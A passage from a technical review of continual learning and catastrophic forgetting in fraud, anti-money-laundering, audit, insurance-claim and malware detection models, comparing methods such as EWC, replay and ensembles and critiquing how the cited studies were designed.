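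Tuning probably does not fully explain the result. If the penalty had been too weak to matter, EWC should have forgotten about as much as plain updating, but it forgot more. There is also no obvious reason why penalising weight changes would produce higher peaks on newly learned payments. The EWC version may have differed from the plain one in some other way, such as the optimiser or the number of training steps.

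Another possibility is an error in the Fisher term, which the paper describes as the inverse of importance. This is probably a slip in the wording, but if the code did use the inverse, that could have made forgetting worse. The code is private, so readers can't check.

It is also unclear where the EWC code came from. Lebichot and colleagues say they used code from the original EWC paper, but van de Ven notes that no official code accompanied it. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, sum the gradients over a batch before squaring them, while the exact calculation squares each example's gradient separately. The batch version needs a much larger λ, so if the study used similar code, a λ of 0.01 might have given almost no protection.

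The study also departs from the original EWC method by using a moving anchor. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) describes the original as keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task. The result is best read as evidence about one version of EWC tuned for new alerts, not about EWC in general.

### How much the differences can bear

In the 2024 study, the standard deviation of daily Pr@100 ranges from 6 to 8 percentage points, while most methods differ by less than two points on average. These differences could still be meaningful, because all methods face the same days, and a day with little fraud lowers every score. Whether they are depends on how much the gap between two methods varies from day to day, which the paper does not report. With 13 methods and 70 days, two methods must differ by about 2.2 places in average rank for the rank test to find a significant difference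 at the usual 5% level.

The two Lebichot studies tested five of the same policies on the same data, which allows a rough check on chance effects in training. Each policy's average Pr@100 differs by no more than 0.14 points between the studies, and its AUPRC by no more than 0.26. For example, the negative correlation ensemble had a Pr@100 of 26.22% in 2021 and 26.24% in 2024. A gap of two points is therefore unlikely to come from random starting weights. But because both studies used the same 70 days, their agreement is little evidence of how the methods would rank in another season.

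All the results also depend on one company's features and one confidential network design. A larger network might memorise more of each chunk, and a smaller one might benefit less from frozen layers. Scaling could matter too, since *CLeAN* (2026) reports that replay, A-GEM and EWC perform very differently on tabular data depending on how it is normalised. The 2021 paper says only that all data were standardised. If the means and standard deviations came from the entire stream, every model had a little information about the future. If they came from the first 61 days, later values could drift outside the range the network had trained on.

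*Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) supports the main contrast between plain updating and replay. It tested detectors on sequences of separate tasks. On a benchmark combining several datasets, plain sequential training produced forgetting scores of 46.7 and 39.9 for two types of detector, and replay usually reduced forgetting substantially. Those tasks change more abruptly than payments do from one day to the next, so the size of the effect does not carry over to fraud detection.

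### Keeping old models in an ensemble

An operator can also preserve old knowledge by keeping old models unchanged. Paldino, Lebichot and colleagues tested this in *The role of diversity and ensemble learning in credit card fraud detection* (2022; journal issue 2024), using random forests on Worldline payments from two unnamed European countries. The data run from 2 April to 30 September 2018. One country had 54.8 million payments with 0.200% fraud, and the other had 30.0 million with 0.288%.

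Each day, the researchers trained a new forest on 30 days of data, with a seven-day label delay. The ensemble held seven forests, and each new one replaced an old one. The simplest rule dropped the oldest forest, and another dropped one at random. The remaining rules dropped the forest whose removal left the most diverse ensemble, according to one of five diversity measures. The most successful measure, double fault, counts how often two forests misclassify the same payment and favours ensembles in which this is rare.

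| Method | Pr@100, country 1 | Pr@100, country 2 | Calibrated AUPRC, country 1 | Calibrated AUPRC, country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static forest | 10.6% | 25.2% | 15.9% | 10.1% |
| Newest forest only | 14.4% | 24.4% | 17.7% | 9.2% |
| Seven newest forests | 30.7% | 51.3% | 28.0% | 18.0% |
| Random choice of seven | 31.1% | 51.7% | 27.5% | 17.8% |
| Diverse choice (double fault) | 31.1% | 52.5% | 28.1% | 18.1% |

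The ensembles did not differ significantly from one another, whether their forests were chosen for diversity, for recency or at random. Giving more weight to forests with a better recent Pr@100 made no significant difference either. In the second country, however, the diverse ensemble outperformed the newest forests by about 20 percentage points on some days, which Paldino and colleagues interpret as a possible benefit of older knowledge.

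They also see the large gap between single forests and ensembles as evidence that historical knowledge is valuable, but the seven newest forests add little history to the newest one, since even the oldest and newest of the seven share 24 of their 30 training days. A simpler explanation is that each forest had only ten trees. If each tree votes yes or no, a ten-tree forest can produce only eleven different scores, and far more than 100 payments may tie for the top. Seven forests have 70 trees in total, so they can separate those payments more finely. A single forest of 70 trees would have been a useful control.

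The diverse ensemble did clearly outperform all the others on an artificial stream of 1.75 million transactions. In the first week of each month, purchases between €40 and €50 were fraudulent. The range moved to €50–70 in the second week, €70–90 in the third and €90–100 in the fourth, and the cycle repeated each month. Old models can therefore be useful when strong past patterns return regularly. The reason for the ensemble's advantage is less certain, because if the training window was still 30 days long, almost every forest would have been trained on all four patterns.

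The real payments offered little opportunity for such a benefit because they cover six months, too short for an annual pattern to return. The extract in the two Lebichot studies is probably the first 153 days of the same stream for country 1, since the fraud rates match and one of its test days was 18 July 2018. If so, its 70 test days ran from late June to early September. Lebichot and colleagues propose testing longer streams next, to see whether a model still recognises patterns such as Christmas shopping when they return.

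## Tests on other card, insurance, accounting and trade data

The Worldline researchers replayed payments in date order, held back labels for a week and, in the 2024 study, retested the model on earlier days. Most studies on other financial data do only one or two of these. Some retest a model on old data but present the data in an artificial order, while others keep the date order but test only on new records.

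### Old laundering patterns and old regions

*Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* is mainly a review, but it also includes experiments that measure forgetting directly. The experiments used a graph neural network, which scores an account or transaction partly from the others it is linked to. The network was trained on a series of tasks, with no label delay, and retested on all earlier tasks after each one.

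Their first dataset, from IBM, contains 5.1 million simulated transactions, about 0.1% of them laundering. The launderers follow eight patterns, such as a fan-out, in which one account pays many others, and a cycle, in which the money returns to its starting point. The first task combined legitimate transactions with one pattern, and each later task added another pattern as a new class, in an order the reviewers chose. The table shows results after five passes over each task's data. MAS (memory aware synapses) protects the weights that most affect the network's output.

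| Method | Average score on the eight tasks | Average forgetting | Score on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.0001 |
| EWC | 0.139 | 0.627 | 0.0002 |
| Distillation | 0.134 | 0.892 | 0.0001 |
| MAS | 0.143 | 0.832 | 0.0001 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 0.207 | 0.228 | 0.278 |

The score is micro-F1, which here equals the share of correct answers. Most methods did little better than 0.125, the average for a network that recognised one task perfectly and none of the others. These methods scored close to zero on all data because they labelled almost every legitimate transaction as laundering.

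That collapse is partly due to the experimental design, which puts the legitimate transactions in the first task. A daily chunk of card payments consists almost entirely of legitimate transactions, so a fraud model is not at comparable risk of forgetting them. The effect of longer training is more relevant to payments. With plain updating, average forgetting rose abruptly, from 0.33 with two passes per task to 0.98 with ten. Wider networks also forgot more, while the order of the patterns made little difference on average.

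The second dataset, Elliptic, has a real chronological order. It contains about 204,000 Bitcoin transactions in 49 time steps, and a dark market closed suddenly at step 43. With each step treated as a task and ten training passes, forgetting was 0.058 for plain updating and 0.001 for gradient episodic memory. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because only about a tenth of the labelled transactions are illicit. A model that flagged nothing would score about 0.90, and most of the reported scores are close to that.

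Gradient episodic memory, which uses stored examples to block harmful updates, ranked best on average on both datasets. The review concludes that methods using stored data suit laundering detection best, where the law allows storing it. This fits the 2024 Worldline ranking, in which only EWC forgot more than plain updating. However, the review describes plain updating as seemingly the best at avoiding forgetting in that study.

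Li, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting Prevention for Cross-regional Fraud Detection with Heterogeneous Trade Graph*, also retested their model on old data, but each of their tasks was a region. They considered a company that expands into one region after another and wants a single model that still works in the earlier ones. They used card payments from five regions of the United States, with 10,673 to 14,513 payments each, and trained on the regions in a shuffled order. They held out a random 30% of each region's payments for testing, so the model could not score higher by memorizing individual payments.

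Their graph links each payment to its customer, its merchant and the hour of the day. To limit forgetting, they replay 15% of the previous region's payments, along with synthetic payments generated around that sample's average, and add an EWC-style penalty. The final model had an average AUC of 98.2% over the five regions, compared with 97.1% for replay without the penalty and 94.5% for ordinary EWC.

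Forgetting may not have been the main difficulty, however. The same network without any protection against forgetting averaged 96.7%, more than any of the six standard continual learning methods in the comparison. The paper does not make clear whether this version was trained on the regions in sequence or started afresh in each, so its score is not a reliable measure of forgetting. It scored 99.5% on the last region, compared with 99.0% for the protected model. Li and colleagues suggest that remembering the earlier regions may have reduced the protected model's performance on the last one.

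The paper describes the data as real, but the payments are almost certainly simulated. Each of the five regions has between 698 and 700 merchants, which would be very unlikely in real trade. A model would also forget less across regions that share most of their merchants and their simulated fraud patterns than across real ones.

### A discontinued department in a city's accounts

Forgetting can also cause false alarms about legitimate payments. *Continual Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Continuous Auditing* (Hemati, Schreyer and Borth, 2021) studied this with public payment records from Philadelphia and Chicago. Its autoencoder compresses each payment and tries to reconstruct it, and auditors examine the payments it reconstructs worst. If a city winds down a department, a model that has forgotten the department's normal business may reconstruct the department's last few payments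 poorly.

For each city, Hemati and colleagues sampled payments from the ten busiest departments and divided them into ten artificial periods. They then made one department's payments decline steadily or stop abruptly. The order of the periods is therefore invented. Label delay does not arise because the autoencoder uses no fraud labels.

They compared five ways of training. One used only the latest period, as audits commonly do, and another used all periods together. The other three updated the model period by period: one with no protection against forgetting, one with EWC and one with a replay buffer of 500 payments. The table shows the average reconstruction error for the dwindling department minus that of the other department with the highest error. A positive number means the dwindling department's legitimate payments look the most suspicious.

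| Training | Philadelphia, steady decline | Philadelphia, abrupt end | Chicago, steady decline | Chicago, abrupt end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest period only | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| All periods together | −1.36 | −1.36 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| Plain updating | 0.56 | 1.82 | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| EWC | 0.91 | 2.03 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Replay | −1.08 | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.19 |

Hemati and colleagues conclude that continual learning reduces the risk of false alerts. Their figures support this for replay, but much less for plain updating and EWC. Except in Philadelphia's steady decline, those two methods made the department look more anomalous than it did to a model that had never seen the earlier periods. Replay was also erratic in Chicago's steady decline, with a standard deviation of 1.5 over five runs.

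They also planted 20 anomalies in the last period. Ten had rare individual values, which usually point to errors. The other ten combined ordinary values in unusual ways, as someone hiding fraud might. The Philadelphia model trained only on the latest period had an average error of 7.0 on the unusual combinations and 6.6 on the dwindling department's honest payments, so an auditor could hardly have told them apart. With plain updating the errors were 34.1 and 3.9, and with replay they were 47.7 and 2.2. In Chicago, the model trained only on the latest period had a higher error on the honest payments than on the planted combinations.

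Earlier data helped here even when the model had no protection against forgetting. This is probably because the model learns from all departments which values normally go together, so new data keep reinforcing that knowledge, while knowledge of one department fades once that department's payments stop. The test is small, and it reports average errors instead of the number of anomalies an auditor would find.

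None of these experiments tests the updated model on data from an earlier period. The dwindling department is an indirect test of forgetting, because its last payments show whether the model still recognises a pattern that has become rare.

### A year of insurance claims

In *Pre-trained Online Contrastive Learning for Insurance Fraud Detection* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested daily updates on a much longer real sequence. Their dataset has about 550,000 dated medical insurance claims, with fraud labels assigned by experts. They used one year of the data, training the model on the first 15 days and then updating it daily. Each day's claims form a graph that links claims with the same patient or medical provider.

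Their method, POCL, begins with contrastive pre-training. One network turns each claim into a list of features, mixing in information from linked claims. Training moves the features of claims with the same label closer together and pushes those of fraudulent and legitimate claims apart. A second network then learns to classify claims from these features. The contrastive term stays in the loss during daily updates, which should keep the two groups apart as claims change.

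The updates also use a penalty called Temporal MAS. After each day t, the method estimates how strongly a small change in each weight would affect the model's output. If Ω_t is that estimate, the running importance of the weight is

I_t = λI_{t−1} + (1 − λ)Ω_t

The penalty multiplies this importance by the squared change in the weight since the previous day. Ordinary MAS adds up importance from all earlier tasks, whereas this version lets it fade. With λ = 0.9, one day's contribution shrinks to about 4% of its initial size after 30 more updates. This helps the model drop outdated patterns, but a Christmas pattern would have lost nearly all its protection by spring. Because the penalty measures change from the previous day's weights, it can slow a long drift but not stop it, like the Worldline version of EWC.

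The table gives averages over the online period. Training time covers the whole process.

| Model | AUC | F1 | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, first 15 days only | 68.72% | 46.70% | 3.16 min | 2.13 GB |
| Plain online updating | 70.48% | 48.32% | 3.54 min | 2.21 GB |
| Experience replay | 73.11% | 52.58% | 3.64 min | 2.98 GB |
| PCGNN | 78.71% | 60.45% | 10.4 min | 9.34 GB |
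| POCL | 80.34% | 63.53% | 3.62 min | 2.35 GB |
| Full retraining | 80.58% | 63.77% | 97.4 min | 11.4 GB |

POCL came within a quarter of a point of full retraining's AUC in about a twenty-seventh of the time. Full retraining used all the data so far, including old claims that POCL did not store.

Plain updating was ten points behind retraining, but forgetting may not explain the whole gap, because a model that trains briefly on one day's claims may also learn too little from them. Network design also mattered. PCGNN, a fraud network built to handle unequal class sizes, has no mechanism for continual learning, yet its average AUC was well above that of replay. Its accuracy started high and then fell quickly.

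Zhang and colleagues then removed each part of POCL in turn. Without Temporal MAS, the model started well but lost more accuracy later. Without the pre-training, it declined less but was less accurate overall. They interpret the slower decline as reduced forgetting, but it could also result from better adaptation to new claims. They never rescored earlier days, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations.

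Fraud is also much more common among the claims than among card payments, which makes the task easier. About 38.1% of the claims are fraudulent, so flagging every claim would give an F1 of about 55% for the fraud class, more than the plain online and replay models achieved. The dataset averages at most about 1,500 claims a day, about 570 of them fraudulent. Worldline's stream has a similar number of daily frauds among about 200 times as many records.

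Labels were available for each day's update, whereas a real insurer might need months to investigate a claim. The importance estimate could be computed before the label arrived, because it depends on the model's output and not on the label, but the rest of the update would be delayed.

POCL also did well on two sets of online reviews, from Amazon and Yelp. Zhang and colleagues simulated the timestamps for both, so the results show that the method works on other graphs but not that it can keep up with real changes in fraud.

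### Chunks, boosted trees and drift alarms

Zhang and colleagues cite several earlier studies of incremental fraud detection. Anowar and Sadaoui (2021) proposed learning from successive chunks of data to detect fraud in online auctions. Sadreddin and Sadaoui (2022) combined incremental updates with transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned from one dataset when training it on another. Bayram, Köroğlu and Gönen (2020) applied incremental gradient-boosted trees to card transactions. Zhang and colleagues object that such methods often ignore the timing of fraud and the links between records.

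*ROSFD* (Vivek, 2025) updates a classifier only when a drift detector reports a change, rather than on every chunk. The classifier first trains on 30% of a dataset, and the rest arrives in batches. Vivek tested ten classifiers and three detectors on five datasets. The ADWIN detector generally gave the best scores, and adaptive random forests did best among the classifiers. On the card data, the forest scored 0.769 with ADWIN and 0.737 without a detector, while two single-tree methods did worse with ADWIN than without a detector.

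These scores are weak evidence about drift. Vivek split each dataset at random, so the initial training data come from the same period as the stream. Labels arrive without delay, and the published algorithm appears to train on a batch that raises an alarm before predicting it. A detector with more alarms would then look better because the classifier had already seen more of the labels it was tested on, and ADWIN caused more updates than the other two detectors. On a network-attack dataset, ADWIN led to over 100 updates without improving the forest's score.

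The card results may not concern fraud. One classifier has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 0.781 on the card data, but a classifier that never raises an alert should have a specificity of 1. The corresponding figure on the customer-churn data, which are 80% negative, is 0.798. The "specificity" column therefore seems to show the share of negative predictions that are correct. If so, the card data seem to contain about 22% positives, whereas the paper gives the share of fraud as 0.06%. One of the paper's charts also labels them as credit card default data.

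The study does not test old records after an update, so it cannot show whether updating only on alarms reduces forgetting.

### When the definition of fraud changes

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) addresses how the labels of old payments can change when the operator adopts a new rule. For example, if a monitoring policy lowers the threshold above which it treats payments as suspicious from 5,000 to 3,000, only stored payments between the two limits need new labels. Replaying them with their old labels would teach the model a rule that no longer applies.

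Lamaakal's method compares the old and new rules and finds the affected payments using provenance, a record of which conditions produced each label. It relabels those that the new rule can decide automatically and sends ambiguous ones to a person. It then updates the model on the changed records and on some whose labels are certain to have stayed the same, which work like a replay buffer with checked labels. The system also stores earlier rules and models in case an old definition returns.

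Lamaakal built a benchmark with financial, demographic, security and graph data. On average, the method reprocessed 14.7% of the stored records and reached 92.3% accuracy. An update took 179 seconds, compared with 993 for relabelling everything and retraining. The method retained 94.6% of the affected records, so it seems to have missed about one in twenty of those whose labels should have changed.

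The benchmark creates changes by revising rules, so it does not replay a real fraud stream. When a rule can be applied automatically, the new label is available immediately, and only ambiguous cases have to wait for a person to review them. The method relies on old records, but relabelling them correctly is different from retaining a fraud pattern through later training. The approach suits compliance rules better than stolen-card fraud, where a new policy cannot generate the labels.

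### A burst of fraud in the eighth week

In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) replayed nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in their original order and made each week's labels available only after a two-week lag. The sample has 16,140 transactions, of which 813 are frauds. It includes every known fraud but only some of the legitimate payments, so the 5.04% fraud rate is artificially high.

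The system uses a large language model whose weights never change. The model reads the current transaction, up to 15 of the user's most recent ones and a summary of how quickly they followed one another. It then assigns a risk level from 1 to 5, and the system blocks the payment at level 4 or above.

The system learns only by changing a separate list of rules. Each week, a second language model analyzes frauds the system missed and generates conditions that might catch similar ones. An ordinary program tests these conditions on past data and accepts only those with enough evidence. The rules can block a level-3 payment or release a level-4 payment, but cannot change other decisions.

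Tan and colleagues compared the system with two versions of CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, one static and one retrained monthly. The table shows percentage-point differences from static CatBoost when each system blocks 982 payments. Dollar recall is the share of fraudulent money a system stops.

| System | Precision | Recall | Dollar recall | Recall in the week-eight burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
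| CatBoost, retrained monthly | +3.8 | +4.6 | +5.4 | +10.2 |
| SR-Fraud | +6.8 | +8.2 | +7.3 | +34.5 |

Over the whole period, none of SR-Fraud's advantages over monthly retraining was statistically significant. But in week eight, fraud surged to 235 cases, 206 of them from a coordinated series of small payments, and SR-Fraud caught about 50 more of those than the retrained CatBoost did.

SR-Fraud could not have learned this from the burst, because the labels arrived after the test ended. The language model detected the attack from the users' recent behaviour, and even without rules it caught far more of the burst than CatBoost. In a test on users with at least three earlier transactions, it blocked 4.5% of payments with the correct history and 60.6% when Tan and colleagues gave it another user's history.

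With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 as the language model and each system at its usual threshold, the rules raised F1 by 6.2 points. Rules written before the nine weeks began account for about 5.8 of those points, and the changes learned each week added only 0.4. The weekly changes raised dollar recall more, by 4.3 points.

Checking the rules before use was important. In a comparison system, the language model wrote its own weekly notes and used them without testing them. That system blocked 14.8% of payments with Sonnet 4.6 and 41.4% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

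The sample may also favour the language model over CatBoost. It includes only payments that Coinbase's existing screening had allowed, and the paper describes such screening as typically using boosted trees and rules. The sample may therefore lack frauds that a tree model like CatBoost catches easily.

Tan and colleagues scored each week only once, so they did not measure performance on old data. Their system is unlikely to forget a fraud just because it disappears for a while, since the language model's weights stay fixed and the system drops a rule only after at least eight matching payments provide evidence against it. The rule can therefore stay on the list until the fraud returns. The version with Sonnet 4.6 began with five rules, added eight and dropped two.

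An operator can still lose performance by replacing the language model. Without the rules, Sonnet 5's F1 was 16.8 points lower than Sonnet 4.6's on the same payments, and newer versions of Opus and GPT also did worse than their predecessors. For GPT, precision rose while recall fell sharply, so much of the loss may come from using the risk scale more cautiously. Sonnet 5 lost both precision and recall, which a change in caution alone would not normally cause.

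## Forgetting in malware, network and image classification

Malware analysts record both whether a program is malicious and which family it belongs to, so researchers can build two kinds of stream from the same files. In a same-task stream, the model always separates malicious programs from benign ones while both keep changing, much as in fraud detection. Models forget far more in a new-class stream, where they have to name the malware family and each update adds families they have never seen.

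### The same malware in two kinds of stream

Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022), in *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, compared 11 continual learning methods on EMBER, a dataset that describes Windows programs by 2,381 features. Their same-task stream had twelve monthly chunks from 2018. For the new-class stream, they trained a network on 50 malware families and then added five more in each of ten updates, using 337,035 files in all. In another experiment, they split the 100 families into 20 groups of five and gave the network each test file's group. The table gives mean accuracy over each sequence. iCaRL stores typical examples of each class and assigns a file to the class whose examples it most resembles.

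| Method | Malicious or benign, monthly | New families | New families, group known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | 93.1% | 26.6% | 75.7% |
| EWC | 92.8% | 8.4% | 85.9% |
| Distillation | 93.2% | 11.9% | 93.9% |
| Generative replay | 93.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| Experience replay | 75.9% | 28.0% | 94.0% |
| iCaRL | – | 62.8% | – |
| Training on all data so far | 95.9% | 87.7% | 97.1% |

Training on all the data beat plain updating by 2.8 percentage points on the monthly stream and by 61 points on the new families. Forgetting may not account for even the full 2.8-point gap, because the network trained on all the data got more training by going through the old files again each month.

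Much of the knowledge that seemed lost was still in the network. With distillation, its accuracy was 11.9% when it could choose any family and 93.9% when it had to choose among the five in the correct group. Random guessing among five would be 20% accurate, and the two experiments grouped the families differently, but neither explains a gap of 82 points.

### Why adding classes causes more forgetting

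A classifier with several classes computes an output z for each class k and converts the outputs into probabilities p. If y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the usual loss is

∂loss/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

When an update contains only new families, y is 0 for every old family in every record. Each training step therefore lowers the old families' outputs, and no record raises them again. The network can lower these outputs by changing one constant per class, even if it keeps all the features that distinguish the old families. This would explain why the network performed so much better when it was given the group.

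A fraud model has the same two classes throughout, and a daily chunk normally contains both. The average gradient over a chunk for the constant in the model's output is the mean fraud score minus the share of fraud. If both are 0.2%, the upward and downward pushes on the constant cancel. The remaining risk is interference between patterns that share features, as in the two-weight model.

Mistaking one malware family for another counts as an error in a new-class stream, but a detector that only has to block malware would still block the file. Similarly, a bank that confuses two types of fraud still stops the payment.

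Still, a small average loss can hide the complete loss of one pattern. About half of EMBER's labelled files are malicious, so forgetting a family that makes up 1% of the malware lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. The mix of families also changes quickly. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) counted 913 families in January's files, of which only 551 appeared again in February, alongside 425 new ones. Forgetting affects accuracy even less when the positive class is as rare as fraud, so the small losses on malware don't guarantee a small loss in Pr@100.

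### Network attacks with and without normal traffic

In the previous section's anti-laundering benchmark, legitimate transactions appeared only in the first task, and most methods then lost the ability to recognise them. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this design matters, using CICIDS2017, a dataset of 1.14 million network connections after cleaning. About 77% of the connections are benign, and the rest belong to seven kinds of attack.

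A transformer learned the attacks in four steps. Benign traffic appeared only in the first step in one version and in all four steps in the other. The table shows results after the last step. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and gives all eight classes equal weight. Each replay percentage is the share of each class's training records that the buffer kept.

| Method | Accuracy, benign once | Forgetting, benign once | Accuracy, benign always | Macro-F1, benign always | Forgetting, benign always |
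|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain updating | 0.5% | 100.0 points | 77.1% | 0.354 | 17.2 points |
| EWC | 3.2% | 91.1 points | 77.0% | 0.349 | 17.3 points |
| Distillation | 7.0% | 81.2 points | 78.3% | 0.583 | 11.5 points |
| iCaRL, 2,000 records | 87.7% | 5.3 points | 94.7% | 0.724 | 0.1 points |
| Balanced replay, 1% | 99.5% | 0.2 points | 99.8% | 0.964 | 0.1 points |
| Balanced replay, 10% | 99.9% | 0.0 points | 99.9% | 0.996 | 0.0 points |
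| All data together | 100.0% | – | 99.6% | 0.980 | – |

Plain updating lost the earlier attacks even when benign traffic was present at every step, although its accuracy was much higher in that version. The attacks from the last step make up 0.5% of the test set, and together with benign traffic they make up 77.1%. These shares match the accuracy scores without and with benign traffic at every step, so in both versions the network probably recognised only what the last step contained.

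A fraud model receives genuine payments every day, so it is most likely to forget types of fraud that have stopped appearing. The risk is smaller than for these attacks, though, because each attack had a separate output that the model could forget.

Ariffin and colleagues found a similar pattern with three other networks, but they used one dataset and one random seed, and they chose the order of the attacks themselves. A model trained on all the data should score the same regardless of that order, yet it scored 99.97% in one version and 99.55% in the other, so differences of less than half a point between the replay settings mean little.

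### Old and new apps in a drifting stream

Remembering old data better does not necessarily help a model with new data. In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) updated malware detectors every three months on two same-task streams of Android apps, holding out 20% of each chunk for testing. The ELSA stream has 75,000 apps from 2017–2019, and the TESSERACT stream covers 2014–2018.

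On past and current apps, training on all the data so far raised F1 from 84.5% with plain updating to 87.8% on ELSA, and from 88.8% to 93.9% on TESSERACT. On current and later apps, F1 was 82.7% with either method on ELSA and rose only from 75.1% to 75.8% on TESSERACT. Plain updating had forgotten information, but that information was of little use on later apps. Similarly, in the Worldline studies, daily updating did about as well as daily retraining on new payments.

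Averages over later apps also don't account for an attacker who deliberately reuses malware the model has forgotten. Rahman, Coull and colleagues call this a retrograde malware attack. Launderers might similarly return to an old method.

*ADAPT* (2025) reports mixed results from monthly updates on two Android datasets. It tests the final model on each of the first twelve test months and compares it with the model from just before that month. On Drebin, the final boosted trees and neural network both scored lower than the earlier models. On APIGraph, the final neural network scored higher, which the paper presents as evidence that it had not forgotten. But the earlier models had not yet trained on the month they were tested on, so the final model could have forgotten some of what it learned and still scored higher. A fairer comparison would use each model's score just after it trained on that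 month.

### Simple replay against elaborate remedies

On the monthly EMBER stream, replaying a random sample of old files worked better than any of the 11 standard methods. In separate runs, Rahman, Wright and Coull added a random 1% of all earlier files to each update, which raised mean accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%. Adding 20% raised it to 95.0%, and using all earlier files raised it to 96.4% but took about twice the training effort.

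It is therefore odd that the method labelled experience replay scored only 75.9% in the main comparison, 17 points below plain updating. In *MADAR*, its accuracy on the monthly stream fell from 80.6% to 70.0% as its budget grew. On a stream of Android apps it scored between 40% and 49%, although calling every app benign would have scored about 89%. The implementation was probably faulty, perhaps in how it balanced the classes. A large lead over this baseline is therefore weak evidence that a new method works well, and random replay is a better comparison.

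*MADAR* includes that comparison. Its method draws half of the replayed malware from typical members of each family and half from outliers. The table compares it with random replay on EMBER, using the MADAR variant suited to each stream.

| Old files replayed per update | Monthly, random | Monthly, diverse | New families, random | New families, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | – | – | 51.9% | 66.4% |
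| 1,000 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 75.4% | 79.4% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| 20,000 | – | – | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% | – | – |

Careful selection added 14.5 points when 100 files had to represent dozens of families, but only about one point with 20,000 files. On the monthly stream, it made little difference. Rahman, Coull and colleagues reported 85.8% with careful selection, compared with 66.8% for the best earlier method, but random replay reached 84.6%.

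Both replay methods draw on an archive of all earlier files. The budget limits only how many of those files each update uses, so the methods save training time but not storage. A bank that has to delete old payment records could not use this setup.

Generative replay doesn't need an archive of past data, but it barely improved on plain updating in either EMBER stream. Rahman, Wright and Coull suggest that such methods may fail because of the strict rules linking malware features. The prototype method for tabular data by García-Santaclara and colleagues stays closer to real records, so it may work better under such rules.

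Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FreeMOCA*, store no examples at all. After each update, they combine the old and new weights in every layer ℓ:

merged weights = (1 − λ_ℓ) × old weights + λ_ℓ × new weights

The layers that changed most get a smaller λ, so they stay closer to their old values. The method resembles moment matching, except that the newest network's share does not shrink as the stream gets longer.

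On new EMBER families, *FreeMOCA* reached a mean accuracy of 66.3%, compared with 22.9% for plain updating and 88.5% for training on all the data. Using λ = 0.6 for every layer gave 65.2%, so most of the benefit came from averaging rather than from adjusting each layer. Forgetting was only 0.6 points, against 44.8 for EWC. Because *FreeMOCA* forgot so little but still finished 22 points behind full training, it probably learned the new families poorly. Random replay of 500 files reached 70.3% in *MADAR*, on a similar stream but with a different network. On the monthly stream, *FreeMOCA* reached 93.6%, about the same as random replay of 1,000 files.

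### Photographs and equal computing time

Elaborate methods look worse still when every method gets the same computing time. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) tested this on photographs. They let each method store all earlier photographs but limited the computation for each update. Their streams had 20 to 200 steps. Some added new classes, while another presented landmark photographs in date order.

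Drawing stored photographs uniformly at random did at least as well as every method tested for choosing examples, distilling from the old model or training only part of the network. Because total computation was fixed, extra steps such as running the old model for distillation left less of it for training.

Replaying old data also reduced forgetting on the time-ordered web text in *TiC-LM*, but neither that study nor the photograph study involves a class as rare as fraud. The photograph result is a good reason to include random replay in every comparison, although a fraud team would still need to balance the classes. Replay had mixed results on Worldline's payments.

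### Retraining malware classifiers on an alarm

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an operator could retrain less often by waiting for signs of drift. Each model separated two of five Android malware families, and the tests covered all 20 ordered pairs. The files of one family arrived in date order, in 56 to 155 batches of 50. A new model trained on 30 files from the current batch and 30 from the other family.

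Their most successful detector, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around most of the files in one batch. It raises an alarm if, in a later batch, the ratio of files outside the boundary to files inside changes by more than a set threshold. It needs no labels of good and bad predictions, which would be an advantage in fraud detection. The table shows results for a neural network.

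| Policy | Accuracy | Models saved compared with retraining every batch |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 82.5% | Nearly all |
| Retrained on an alarm | 94.9% | About 65% |
| Retrained every batch | 96.7% | None |

The design favours retraining. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned each model on the same 40 files they used to test it, so a model rebuilt for every batch benefits each time, while the static model benefits only on its first batch. Labels also arrived without delay, and the reported alarm settings came from an analysis of the accuracy scores. The 1.8-point loss from waiting for an alarm could therefore be larger in practice.

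The static model's accuracy may also understate the drift. Half of every test batch was the same 20 files from the other family. If the static model classified all of those correctly, it was right on only 65% of the files from the changing family.

The experiment does not measure forgetting, because nobody tested the retrained models on earlier batches. Each model was trained on only 30 files from the changing family, so it might have done badly on older files. As in Dasari's simulations, regular retraining gave high accuracy, but here retraining only after an alarm was nearly as accurate and needed about a third as many models.

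### Wrong labels in a replay buffer

Malware labels can change after a file first appears, just as payment labels can change after a late dispute. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) therefore delays adding new files to the replay buffer for a fixed period. The model can still learn from those files immediately, but it does not replay them until their labels have had time to settle.

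Their work also assumes that an analyst can label only about 80 files a day, close to the 100 cards a day in the Worldline experiments. Analysts label the files that are least like the data the method has already been trained on. With partly labelled training data, the method scored 0.810 on later months of a Windows malware dataset, compared with 0.613 for an earlier method under the same limit. The score averages the area under the precision-recall curve over time, so it measures how well the method detects new malware but not whether it still detects old malware.

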